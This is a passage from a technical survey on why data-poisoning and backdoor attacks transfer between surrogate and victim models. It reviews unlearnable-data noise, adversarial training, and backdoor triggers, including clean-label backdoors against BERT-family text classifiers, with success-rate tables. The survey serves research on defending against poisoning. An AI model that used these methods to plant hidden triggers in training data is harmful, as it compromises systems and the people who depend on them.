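| Faint features reversed | 50% | 84% |
| Faint features strengthened | 90% | 92% |

Adversarial training helps in both cases. When the attacker reverses the faint features, the robust classifier uses only the clear one. When the attacker strengthens them, the robust classifier in effect subtracts 0.02 from each average, which returns the faint features to their clean value of 0.01. Strengthening them does little harm in this model because the ideal classifier still uses every feature. Real networks, however, often neglect other features once they learn an easy one, and Tao and colleagues use this to explain the large effect of random class patterns.

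Adversarial training can remove even a plainly visible shortcut. Tao and colleagues used images that combine a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 picture, both of which predict the label. Ordinary networks relied entirely on the digit, so their accuracy fell to about 49%, no better than guessing, when the digits were random. Accuracy with random digits rose to about 90% when adversarial training could change the digit freely but not the picture. An earlier attempt that allowed equal changes to both had failed. Whether adversarial training removes a pattern therefore depends on which changes the developer allows, not on whether the pattern is natural or faint.

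### Noise that survives adversarial training

Error-minimizing noise lowers the loss on each image as it stands, but the developer's search finds nearby images where the loss is still high. Fu and colleagues therefore look for noise that keeps the loss low even after the search:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \max_{\lVert a_i\rVert_\infty\le s}\; \ell(x_i+\delta_i+a_i,\, y_i;\,\theta).$$

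Here $\delta_i$ is the attacker's noise, and $a_i$ is the change that a developer with a training radius of $s$ would make in response. The surrogate is adversarially trained on the noisy images. Fu and colleagues generated noise with five values of $s$ and a perturbation bound of 8, then tested it on ResNet-18s with different training radii. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Victim's radius | Surrogate's radius 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
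|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 13.1% | 20.6% | 20.7% | 27.1% |
| 1 | 27.2% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 25.1% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 25.4% | 27.3% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 46.2% | 30.9% | 35.8% |
| 4 | 89.2% | 86.3% | 75.1% | 47.5% | 48.2% |

In every row, the best surrogate has a radius within 1 of the victim's. This closely parallels Demontis and colleagues' advice to match the victim's regularization. But even the best noise becomes less effective as the victim's radius grows. At a radius of 4, victims kept at least 47.5% accuracy, compared with 89.5% on clean data.

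This method can't work if the surrogate's radius is as large as the perturbation bound, because the search could then cancel the noise and return to the clean image. The noise could therefore never push the loss below its value on the clean image. Tao and colleagues derive their bound from the same fact.

The noise also has to remain effective under ordinary augmentation, so Fu and colleagues average the loss over random transformations of each image. Noise built with a surrogate radius of 4 left victims with a radius of 2 at 30.7% accuracy with this averaging and 91.8% without it.

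Matching the victim's robustness doesn't guarantee transfer between architectures. With a radius of 4 for both models, noise built on a ResNet-18 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.8% to 40.7%. The same noise reduced a VGG-16's accuracy from 87.5% to 65.2%, but a DenseNet-121's only from 83.3% to 81.5%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the DenseNet may be an exception because it learns less well under adversarial training, even from clean data.

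The noise also protects data poorly when some images stay clean. At a radius of 4, a victim trained on the clean fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 79.4% accuracy. Adding the poisoned four-fifths raised this to 88.1%, so the victim learned from images the noise was supposed to protect.

### Poisons that make robust training harder

When the training radius is at least as large as the perturbation bound, a shortcut can't do much harm. If the adversarial loss on the poisoned images is low, Tao and colleagues' bound implies that the loss on the clean originals is low too. A successful poison must therefore make the adversarial loss high.

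In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attack adversarially trained victims by making the features of different classes overlap. They compute the average features of each class with an adversarially trained surrogate. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), one version of the attack pushes each image's features away from the average of its own class, while the other pulls them toward the average of the nearest other class. A robust model then has trouble telling the poisoned classes apart, even with the features it retains after adversarial training.

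When the perturbation bound and the training radius were both 8, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.3 percentage points, about seven times as much as earlier methods. Wen and colleagues compare this drop to discarding 83% of the training data. It is consistent with Tao and colleagues' theorem, which allows large losses on clean data if adversarial training can't fit the poisoned data well, but it is far smaller than the drop shortcuts cause in ordinary victims. Because ordinary and robust models depend on different features, Wen and colleagues also propose a hybrid attack to poison both at once.

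The theorem offers little protection against targeted poisons because it limits only the average loss. A model can classify 9,999 of 10,000 test images correctly and still give the target image the attacker's label. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, designed targeted clean-label poisons against adversarially trained victims. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) instead adapts adversarial training to defend against targeted poisons and backdoors.

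### Robust surrogates in evasion

Evasion researchers have studied in more detail how a surrogate's robustness affects transfer. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained surrogates with a range of perturbation radii. Attacks on ordinary victims transferred better from slightly robust surrogates than from ordinary ones, but transfer declined as the radius grew further.

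They attribute this pattern to two opposing effects. Adversarial training makes the surrogate's loss smoother, so its input gradient changes less from one point to the next. But it also lowers gradient similarity, the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's input gradients. At small radii, the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity. This qualifies Demontis and colleagues' finding that more strongly regularized surrogates are better on average for evasion, since a very smooth surrogate can still have gradients that align poorly with the victim's.

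Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient similarity falls because the altered training images no longer resemble natural ones, so the robust surrogate learns from different data than the victim. In support, they found that four common augmentation methods, including mix-up, also lowered gradient similarity and made attacks transfer less well. They also prove a lower bound on transfer that falls in proportion to $\sqrt{2-2c}$, the distance between two gradients of length 1 whose cosine is $c$. But the bound uses the lowest cosine over all inputs, so a few images with badly aligned gradients can make it uninformative about average transfer.

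Two later studies seem to disagree about whether robust surrogates are better. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, conclude that they are. They used four small ImageNet architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, training each with and without adversarial training. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on public models and found that the best surrogate depends on the victim. The table shows both studies' ImageNet results; for Fenaux and colleagues, it uses the surrogate of median robustness. A stronger attack gives lower accuracy in the first results column and more added error in the second.

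| Surrogate and victim | Accuracy left, Awad and colleagues | Error added, Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary victim | 32.9% | 33.2 points |
| Robust surrogate, ordinary victim | 26.6% | 8.2 points |
| Ordinary surrogate, robust victim | 48.1% | 1.7 points |
| Robust surrogate, robust victim | 13.2% | 4.2 points |

Both studies found that robust surrogates are better against robust victims. They disagree only about ordinary victims, perhaps partly because they used different perturbation sizes. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 per pixel, while Fenaux and colleagues allowed only 4 on ImageNet. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that changes of 16 can damage an image enough to lower accuracy in many models, even if the models share no weakness. In their own tests, they found weak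 transfer between robust and ordinary versions of the same architecture.

How robust the surrogates are may also matter. Fenaux and colleagues took their surrogates from a public ranking of models built to resist attack, whereas Awad and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. If that training made the surrogates only slightly robust, Awad and colleagues' success against ordinary victims would fit Zhang, Hu and colleagues' results.

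Results from one of the nine attacks Fenaux and colleagues tested support the idea that strong robustness itself makes a surrogate worse against ordinary victims. This attack first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, which they think removes some of its robustness. On CIFAR-10, the most robust surrogate then added 89.5 points of error to ordinary victims, nearly as much as the 92.5 points ordinary surrogates added. Averaged over all nine attacks, that surrogate added only 22.2 points.

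Fenaux and colleagues also report that a surrogate's degree of robustness doesn't predict how well attacks transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, divided the ranking into ten groups, and used one model from each as a surrogate. For the nine attacks, the correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The result doesn't contradict Awad and colleagues' comparison of robust with ordinary surrogates, because it covers only robust surrogates attacking robust victims.

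### Which surrogate findings hold for poisons

Robust surrogates have also produced stronger availability poisons against robust victims. Wang, Wang and Wang built the same kind of adversarial poison with an ordinary surrogate and an adversarially trained one, then adversarially trained ResNet-18s on each poison. The poison from the ordinary surrogate had almost no effect, while the one from the robust surrogate lowered accuracy on attacked test images from about 50% to 30%. Against ordinary victims, however, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* found that robust surrogates produce weak poisons.

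This reversal is what the non-robust-feature view predicts if robust victims learn only robust features. But Wang, Wang and Wang used a perturbation bound of 32, four times the usual one, and another of their results undermines the claim that robust features are necessary. Error-minimizing noise, which doesn't need a robust surrogate, lowered accuracy to 13% on attacked images and from 85% to 73% on ordinary images. A strong enough shortcut can therefore harm a robust victim too.

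Robust features were also not sufficient, since only class-targeted poisons worked. Choosing a wrong class at random for each image, or the wrong class the surrogate rated most or least likely, had little effect.

Wang, Wang and Wang's strongest attack trains the surrogate from scratch on the attack's own poisons instead of using one already trained on clean data. It lowered the victim's accuracy to 57% on ordinary images and 0.6% on attacked ones. They attribute the improvement to the surrogate following the victim's training more closely.

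The evidence that slightly robust surrogates work better against ordinary victims is much weaker for poisons. The closest test is the first row of Fu and colleagues' table, where raising the surrogate's radius from 0 to 1 lowered the victim's accuracy from 15.2% to 13.1%. On CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, the same change made the noise slightly less effective. These victims were already close to random guessing, so there was little room for improvement. They also had the same architecture as the surrogate.

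Neither study tests whether smoothness and gradient similarity explain these results. Fu and colleagues attribute their results to the loss that remains after the developer's search, while Wang, Wang and Wang attribute theirs mainly to shared robust features. Both studies concern availability poisons, so they don't show whether an attacker with a targeted poison should match the surrogate's robustness to the victim's.

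## Why optimized backdoor triggers transfer or fail

A backdoor attacker changes the training data and, later, the test input. The victim has to learn to link some pattern with the attacker's chosen class, and the trigger has to produce that pattern at test time. Attackers use surrogates for different parts of this process, so no single explanation of transfer covers every backdoor. If the training data contain the trigger itself, the victim can learn it directly. If they contain only a substitute built on the surrogate, the victim has to treat the substitute and the trigger alike, as the surrogate did.

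### Three uses of a surrogate

Hidden Trigger, a clean-label attack, keeps the trigger out of the training data. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker alters images of the chosen class until their features match those of other images that carry the trigger. This is feature collision with triggered images in place of a single target, so the surrogate and victim must share a feature space, as they do when the victim uses a frozen extractor that the attacker has also downloaded. Feature collision works poorly on deep networks trained from scratch, which suggests that Hidden Trigger would too.

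Sleeper Agent, an attack by Souri and colleagues, also hides the trigger but uses gradient matching. It optimizes the poisons so that training on them should change the victim's weights in the same way as training on mislabeled, triggered images, regardless of where the poisons lie in feature space. This effect only partly transfers to a new architecture. With VGG11 victims, the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label fell from 75% to 32% when the surrogate was a ResNet-18 instead of another VGG11.

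In Narcissus, the attacker optimizes the trigger by searching for a faint pattern that already raises the surrogate's score for the chosen class, then adds it to training images of that class. The victim learns the trigger more easily if it relies on the same non-robust features as the surrogate, but it can still learn the pattern from the training images if it doesn't. Narcissus should therefore need less resemblance between surrogate and victim than the other two attacks.

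Reported success rates for Narcissus differ too much to test this. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation bound of 10, Yang, Huang and colleagues measured success rates of 0.5% for Narcissus and 0.7% for Sleeper Agent. But *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reported 39.1% for Narcissus with a budget of 0.01%, or five images. The low rates in the first study can't be due to a difference in architecture, since surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18s. The smaller budget and tighter bound are more likely causes, because Sleeper Agent had reached 85% on ResNet-18s with a 1% budget and a bound of 16.

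### Backdoors made only of wrong labels

FLIP, the attack in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), depends heavily on its surrogate because the attacker can change labels but not images. The attacker could be a crowd worker who labels other people's data. The attacker trains surrogates on ordinary backdoored data, then looks for wrong labels on clean images that would move the surrogates' weights along a similar path. Changing 2% of CIFAR-10's labels caused 99.4% of triggered images to receive the attacker's label, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

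The trigger never appears in the victim's training data, so the victim has to learn its response from natural images that happen to affect the weights in a similar way. Those images can't be identified from their pixels alone. When Jha and colleagues relabeled the images whose pixels best matched the trigger, the attack was weaker. Using a backdoored network's predictions as labels doesn't work either. A new network trained on clean images with those labels responded to the trigger 0.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the backdoored network.

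The surrogates also influence which wrong label each image receives. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examined 1,500 changed labels from an attack meant to make a model classify triggered trucks as deer. Of these, 203 were on images that did not show trucks, and 291 were labels other than "deer". FLIP assigns the wrong class with the highest score, and those scores come from the surrogates' training, so a different surrogate architecture could lead to different labels.

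In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found FLIP extremely sensitive to the victim's architecture. It worked on a PreActResNet18, which resembles the surrogate, but failed on the other architectures they tested. On a vision transformer, it succeeded 3.4% of the time with 3% of the labels changed. Jha and colleagues had reported that FLIP weakens only gradually when the attacker doesn't know the architecture. Jha and colleagues' main experiments used triggered images from one class, whereas Xu, Yang and colleagues wanted triggered images from all non-target classes to receive the target label. That task is harder, which may make the attack more sensitive to differences between the surrogate and the victim.

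Xu, Yang and colleagues' own attack also changes only labels, yet it succeeded more than 90% of the time on all four architectures they tested, including a vision transformer. It uses a generative model to find a natural variation, such as a shift in color, that already appears in some training images. The attacker relabels those images and later edits test inputs to add the same variation, so the victim trains on a natural version of the trigger. The attack reached nearly 100% success after four passes through the data, compared with 11 for BadNets and more than 20 for FLIP.

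Xu, Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the success rate:

$$\text{success rate} \ge 1 - \delta - \varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the victim's error rate on images like the relabeled ones, where any label other than the attacker's counts as an error, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the distribution of triggered inputs differs from the distribution of those images. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, the attack succeeds at least 85% of the time. Neither term compares the victim with a surrogate. But the bound may be uninformative for real images, because $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 whenever a test can reliably distinguish edited images from natural ones.

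The attack can still overfit to the networks used to build it. When Xu, Yang and colleagues removed the part of training that keeps generated images realistic, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 9% at a 1% budget. They think the generator then exploited the network that scored its images, instead of finding a variation that a victim could learn.

### Why a few examples can be enough

A backdoor can need only a few poisons. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) designs poisons with a kernel that predicts the result of training. It attacks a network that distinguishes trucks from deer, using a faint striped pattern as the trigger. The ordinary poisons in the last column are images of trucks with the trigger added and the label "deer".

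| Number of poisons | Designed poisons, on the kernel model | Designed poisons, on the network | Ordinary poisons, on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

It took about 300 ordinary poisons to do as well as 30 designed ones. A few can suffice partly because clean images don't contain the trigger, so they have little effect on how the network responds to it. Clean data can undo an availability poison, but the victim can learn the content of clean images and still learn a trigger.

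For a kernel model, the effect of one poison has an exact formula. Let $r_p$ be the part of the poison's features that no weighted sum of the clean images' features can reproduce, and $r_a$ the same part for a triggered test image. If the poison $x_p$ has the label $y_p$ and the clean model's output for it is $f(x_p)$, adding it to the training data changes the output for the test image by

$$\frac{r_p^\top r_a}{\lVert r_p\rVert^2}\,\big(y_p - f(x_p)\big).$$

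Suppose trucks have the label −1 and deer +1, and the poison is a truck labeled "deer" for which the clean model's output is −1. If the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time, and $r_p$ and $r_a$ are equal, the output for a triggered truck rises by 2, from −1 to +1. If $r_p$ is only a tenth as long as $r_a$, the fraction becomes 0.1/0.01 = 10, and the output rises by 20. The model has to respond steeply to a faint mark to give the marked truck a different label from nearly identical clean trucks, so the full trigger has an exaggerated effect. The designed poisons fit this account, since their triggers became fainter as the number of poisons fell.

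A kernel model fits even a single odd example exactly, but a real network may not, which could explain why one poison worked so much better on the kernel model than on the network. The type of kernel matters too. One poison achieved 100% success on the training data with the neural tangent kernel, while ten achieved only 11% with the Laplace kernel, another standard measure of similarity. Hayase and Oh attribute this to the neural tangent kernel giving distant examples more influence, so one poison can affect many images that look quite different from it.

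The attack depends on an accurate surrogate. Hayase and Oh computed the kernel from a trained network with the victim's architecture. When they used random weights instead, the attack's success rate with ten poisons fell from 72.1% to 11.3%. The kernel for infinitely wide networks gave 23.1%. Poisons from both alternatives worked well on the kernel models used to design them. Yuan and Wu's availability poisons did transfer from infinitely wide networks, perhaps because a simple pattern spread over the whole dataset requires less precision than ten carefully designed images.

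### When the surrogate only guides a choice

The last factor in Hayase and Oh's formula also suggests why clean-label backdoors are harder. If the clean model's output for a correctly labeled deer is already 0.9, the factor is 0.1 instead of 2. An attacker who can't change labels should therefore choose examples that the clean model gets wrong.

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, tested this idea on film reviews. They selected the reviews whose true class a surrogate assigned the lowest probability, then inserted a fixed trigger sentence into them, with a poison budget of 2%. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are pretrained transformers, while the LSTM is an older type of network that processes words in sequence.

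| How the attacker chose the reviews | RoBERTa victim | DistilBERT victim | LSTM victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.7% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| LSTM surrogate | 5.0% | 55.0% | 15.7% |
| BERT surrogate | 90.3% | 73.7% | 16.0% |
| RoBERTa surrogate | 86.3% | 73.7% | 19.3% |
| DistilBERT surrogate | 91.0% | 78.0% | 21.3% |

Choices made with one transformer worked well on the others. Choices made with the LSTM were no better than random ones against RoBERTa, though they helped against DistilBERT. The transformers probably have difficulty with similar reviews, and the less accurate LSTM with different ones. The attack failed on LSTM victims even when the surrogate was also an LSTM, so the last column isn't evidence of poor transfer from transformers to LSTMs. On a dataset of short sentences, the attack succeeded against LSTM victims 84% to 87% of the time with every surrogate.

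An attack on images was much less sensitive to the choice of surrogate. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors in which the wrong label given to a triggered image depends on its original class. The attack used a surrogate to group similar classes and assign each group a distant target class. Changing the surrogate's architecture and optimizer changed the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 by at most 3.28 percentage points.

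This is weak evidence that optimized triggers transfer, because the trigger was a plain white square. The surrogate determined only where each class should go. For that, the classes it represents as similar have to match the victim's, and most good image classifiers probably represent cats as closer to dogs than to trucks.

### A trigger made without a surrogate

Yang, Huang and colleagues derived a trigger mathematically, without a surrogate or image data. The trigger is a checkerboard pattern that slightly brightens and darkens alternating pixels. When they added it to 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, all correctly labeled, the backdoor succeeded 95.7% of the time on a ResNet-18. A clean network assigned triggered images to the attacker's class at most 5.2% of the time, so the victim must have learned the response from the poisons.

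The derivation starts from the idea that a trigger should stand out from the ways natural images vary. Yang, Huang and colleagues measure this for a pattern $\delta$ by

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images' pixels. Suppose two neighboring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Brightening both gives a value of about 1.05, while brightening one and darkening the other gives 20. Natural images often become brighter over a whole area but seldom alternate from pixel to pixel. Yang, Huang and colleagues assume only that neighboring pixels tend to be alike, and prove that a checkerboard then maximizes an approximate version of the measure for patterns that treat all colors equally.

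They also compared it with other patterns, using the same victim architecture, perturbation bound and number of poisons:

| Trigger pattern | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Pattern fitted to CIFAR-10, colors free to differ | 10.2% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2-pixel blocks | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.0% |
| Pattern fitted to CIFAR-10, all colors equal | 93.5% |
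| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

This is strong evidence that learnability matters, because resemblance to a surrogate can't explain differences between triggers made without one. But the measure doesn't fully capture learnability because, as with availability poisons, a pattern can be statistically distinctive and still be hard for a network to learn. The pattern whose colors could differ had more ways to stand out statistically, but it worked far less well than the one with equal colors. The theory also gives horizontal and vertical stripes the same score on square images, but their success rates differ by 26 points.

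Success also varied with the victim. It was between 89% and 99% on four convolutional architectures, but 50% on a compact transformer and 36% on a small vision transformer, all trained from scratch. The attacker did not build the trigger on a ResNet, so the lower rates on transformers must come from the victims themselves rather than from poor transfer. Yang, Huang and colleagues suggest that transformers learn less from a small dataset, and these two were also less accurate on clean images. In a test with pretrained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded almost as often on a Swin-T transformer (79%) as on a ResNet-50 (82%), but the attacker altered 40% of the images in the chosen class.

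Even one image with the checkerboard trigger gave a success rate of 74.4% on CIFAR-10. Hayase and Oh's formula doesn't easily explain this, because the image has the correct label and a clean model would probably already classify it well. But the formula compares fully trained models, and a real network may learn the trigger early in training, before it can classify the image confidently.

The Checkerboard results show that a backdoor can work across architectures without a surrogate, but a surrogate may still help in designing the trigger. Feng and colleagues optimized a trigger so that a surrogate would produce similar features for any image containing it. They then added the trigger to 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and gave those images the attacker's label. On a vision transformer, the attack's success rate was 99.9% with a surrogate of the same architecture and 93.5% with a ResNet-34 surrogate.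 The same change lowered success by only two to three points on two other transformers. Sleeper Agent's success rate fell far more on VGG11 when its surrogate had a different architecture from the victim.

Feng and colleagues attribute this transfer to the sparsely populated regions between classes, arguing that a few poisoned samples there can shift any network's decision boundary. But the optimization may instead have found a pattern that most networks learn easily. Their ablation experiments varied the trigger's strength and the amount of data available to the attacker, and neither distinguishes between the two explanations.

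## Which explanations of evasion transfer hold for poisoning

Researchers first used aligned gradients, model complexity and non-robust features to explain why evasion attacks transfer, and much of the evidence for these explanations still comes from evasion. In evasion, the victim's weights are fixed before the attack, so transfer depends on how similar the trained surrogate and victim are. Transfer in poisoning also depends on how the victim learns, so evidence about trained models only partly applies.

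### How poisoning differs from evasion

Two models can agree on every input and still respond differently to the same poison. Suppose each model always predicts the average of its training data. One is trained on 10 values and the other on 1,000, and both averages are 1. If an attacker adds one value of 12 to each training set, the first model's prediction rises to 2 and the second's to about 1.01. Input gradients and features can't show this difference because they describe only the trained model. The poison gradient is computed through training, so it accounts for how much the other training data limits the poison's effect.

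A victim model can also counteract a poison while training on it. In Shafahi and colleagues' work, the network's early layers learned to separate the poison from the target. Evasion attackers don't face this problem because they only have to move an input across a fixed decision boundary.

Flexible models may resist some poisons for a related reason. A linear classifier can fit a mislabeled example only by tilting its whole boundary, which changes many other predictions. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, changes its predictions only near the mislabeled one. This local effect limits an availability attacker, but it is what a targeted attacker wants. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) suggest in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that targeted poisons may make a network memorize one exception while it generalizes normally elsewhere,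 though they leave a rigorous test to future work.

Some poisons have no counterpart in evasion. Error-minimizing noise, for example, would only make a trained model more confident in the right answer if it were added to a test image. Yet victims trained on images with this noise perform badly, as do victims trained on adversarial poisons, which raise a trained model's loss instead of lowering it. Whether a change raises or lowers a trained model's loss therefore doesn't determine whether it will work as a poison.

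### Where the evasion bounds fail

*TRS* (2021) proves limits on how often an evasion attack transfers, based on the similarity of the two models' input gradients and the smoothness of their losses. Suppose both models classify all clean inputs correctly, and a targeted attack with a straight-line bound of $\epsilon$ always fools the surrogate. The lower limit can then be rearranged as

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; \frac{d_s - d_v - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2c}}{\epsilon - d_v}, \qquad d_v < \epsilon .$$

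Here $c$ is the lowest cosine between the two models' input gradients over all inputs. The distance $d_s$ is roughly the shortest that any input has to move against the surrogate's gradient to receive the attacker's label, and $d_v$ is roughly the longest that any input has to move against the victim's. Curvature in the loss lowers $d_s$ and raises $d_v$, so smoother models have a higher limit.

If $\epsilon$ is 1, $d_s$ is 0.9 and $d_v$ is 0.3, the formula guarantees transfer on 57% of inputs when the cosine is 0.98, 22% when it is 0.9, and none when it is below about 0.82. The bound is informative only if the victim is easier to fool than the surrogate. When the two are the same model, every attack transfers, but the formula guarantees nothing because a model's shortest distance can't exceed its longest.

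The upper limit depends even less on gradient similarity:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{r_s + r_v}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+C)/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2} .$$

In this formula, $r_s$ and $r_v$ are the models' average losses on clean data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either model has on the attacker's label for a clean input. $B$ is the greatest length of an input gradient, $C$ is the highest cosine between the two models' input gradients, and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradients change. The formula applies only if the denominator is positive. The factor in parentheses is 1.71 when the gradients are perpendicular and rises only to 2 when they point in the same direction. The formula gives a low limit mainly when the attack is too weak to fool either model.

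*TRS* provides better evidence that both properties matter. It trained groups of networks to classify handwritten digits together, then attacked each group with full access to its networks. When training only pushed the networks' input gradients closer to perpendicular, the group classified none of the attacked digits correctly. When training also kept those gradients short around each image, accuracy under attack was 93%. However, short gradients also make each network harder to fool on its own, so the improvement doesn't measure transfer alone.

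The proof of the lower limit expands the victim's loss around the clean input:

$$\ell(x+\delta;\theta) \;\le\; \ell(x;\theta) + \delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x;\theta) + \tfrac12\beta\epsilon^2 .$$

This step requires the same weights $\theta$ on both sides, but a targeted poison changes the weights and leaves the target $x$ fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues later tightened the bound by measuring curvature only on the data distribution, but they also assume that the victim has finished training.

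A similar bound for poisoning would have to treat the attacker's loss after training as a function of the poisoned data. It would use poison gradients instead of input gradients and assume that this function is smooth, which is reasonable for regularized logistic regression but not for deep networks. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, starts at $w=0$ and trains in tiny steps on the loss $(w^2-1)^2 - pw$, where the attacker controls $p$. If $p$ is 0.001, the weight ends near 1, and if $p$ is −0.001, it ends near −1. An attacker's loss of $(w-1)^2$ therefore jumps from about 0 to about 4 when $p$ changes by 0.002. The jump stays about that large however small the change in $p$ across zero, so the function has no finite smoothness constant $\beta$.

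*TRS* also includes a bound for two-class problems that doesn't use gradients, and retraining doesn't invalidate it. The bound requires only that both models rarely err on clean inputs and that the attacked inputs are statistically close to natural ones. For example, if an attack fools the surrogate 95% of the time, each model's error rate is 5%, and the two distributions differ by at most 0.05, the attack fools the victim at least 80% of the time. A poisoned victim can meet these conditions. But the bound doesn't cover targeted poisons, which leave the test input unchanged. It also explains little about backdoors, since an attack that meets its conditions would also fool an accurate victim trained only on clean data.

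### What the attacker doesn't know

Most transfer experiments vary only the victim's architecture or learning algorithm. Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker's limits along four dimensions (FAIL): which features the attacker knows, what they know about the victim's algorithm, which training instances they have, and which features they can change (leverage). For example, a malware detector might use a public algorithm but have some secret features.

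They tested an existing evasion attack on handwritten digits and their own targeted poisoning attack, StingRay, on CIFAR-10 photographs and Android apps. For photographs, StingRay alters images of the attacker's chosen class so that they resemble the target in one of the network's hidden layers. For apps, it adds some of a malicious app's features to harmless ones. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on the victim. A range covers experiments in which the attacker lacked different amounts or kinds of knowledge.

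| What the attacker lacks | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| Knowledge of some features | 3–7% | 67–74% | 5–13% |
| The victim's architecture, algorithm or settings | 10–20% | 68–72% | 42–48% |
| Part of the victim's training data | 18% | 76% | 27% |
| Ability to change some features | 4–80% | 72–79% | 13–32% |

A surrogate with one fewer layer, or half as many neurons in its fully connected layers, made the evasion attack far less successful but hardly affected the poisons for photographs. This doesn't show that poisons generally transfer better than evasion attacks, because the two attacks used different datasets. Also, Suciu and colleagues trained the photograph classifier on clean data before updating all its layers on batches that contained poison, so it probably kept many of its original features. They trained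 the app classifier, a linear support vector machine, from scratch on the poisoned data. For that classifier, hiding features from the attacker reduced the poisoning success rate from 50% to 13% or less, much as it did for evasion.

The white-box results show the effect of training more clearly. The evasion attack succeeded 80% of the time on both the attacker's copy of the model and the victim. The poisoning attack, StingRay, succeeded in 78% of attempts on the attacker's copy, but only 70% of all attempts also succeeded on the victim. Suciu and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which did not always process the training examples in the same order.

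Poisons may also depend on the clean examples around them. An attacker with 50,000 photographs of their own succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 69% for an attacker with 45,000. Suciu and colleagues think the attacker with more photographs more often altered ones whose originals were missing from the victim's training set. With 100 targets, the difference could be chance. Evasion doesn't depend on clean examples in this way, because the victim doesn't learn from the attacked input.

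### The explanations compared

The six explanations make different predictions for the two attacks, and researchers have tested the predictions for poisoning to different degrees.

| Explanation | Prediction for evasion | Prediction for poisoning | Tests on poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned gradients | Transfer rises with the alignment of the two models' input gradients. | Transfer rises with the alignment of their poison gradients, or with poison–target alignment inside the victim. | The first version has support for simple classifiers. Measurements for the second compare ResNet-18s with each other. |
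| Complexity | Strongly regularized surrogates are best on average. | The best surrogate is about as regularized as the victim. | Experiments on simple classifiers support this, with exceptions. |
| Shared feature space | An input that imitates another class in the surrogate's features also does so in the victim's. | The victim places the poisons around the target, as the surrogate does. | This holds best for frozen extractors. Gradient matching works without it. |
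| Non-robust features | Attacks transfer between models that use the same faint patterns. | Poisons harm victims that learn the patterns the surrogate uses. | Perturbations that transfer in evasion are stronger poisons. Evidence across architectures is indirect. |
| Shortcuts | A new pattern has no effect on a finished model unless the model already responds to it. | A poison works on any victim that learns its pattern easily. | Patterns made without a surrogate support this for availability poisons and backdoors. |
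| Flat loss landscapes | Surrogates with flatter training losses produce better attacks. | A poison lasts if the attacker's loss stays low around the surrogate's final weights. | Sharpness-aware poisons work better, but the reason is unclear. |

The theory of Demontis and colleagues covers both evasion and poisoning, but doesn't determine in advance which kind of surrogate each attack requires. They recommend different surrogates for the two based on their experiments, so the advice may not hold for other models.

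In a rare comparison, Nakkiran tested the same perturbations as both evasion attacks and poisons. Those that transferred in evasion were also much stronger poisons, which supports the non-robust-feature explanation within one architecture.

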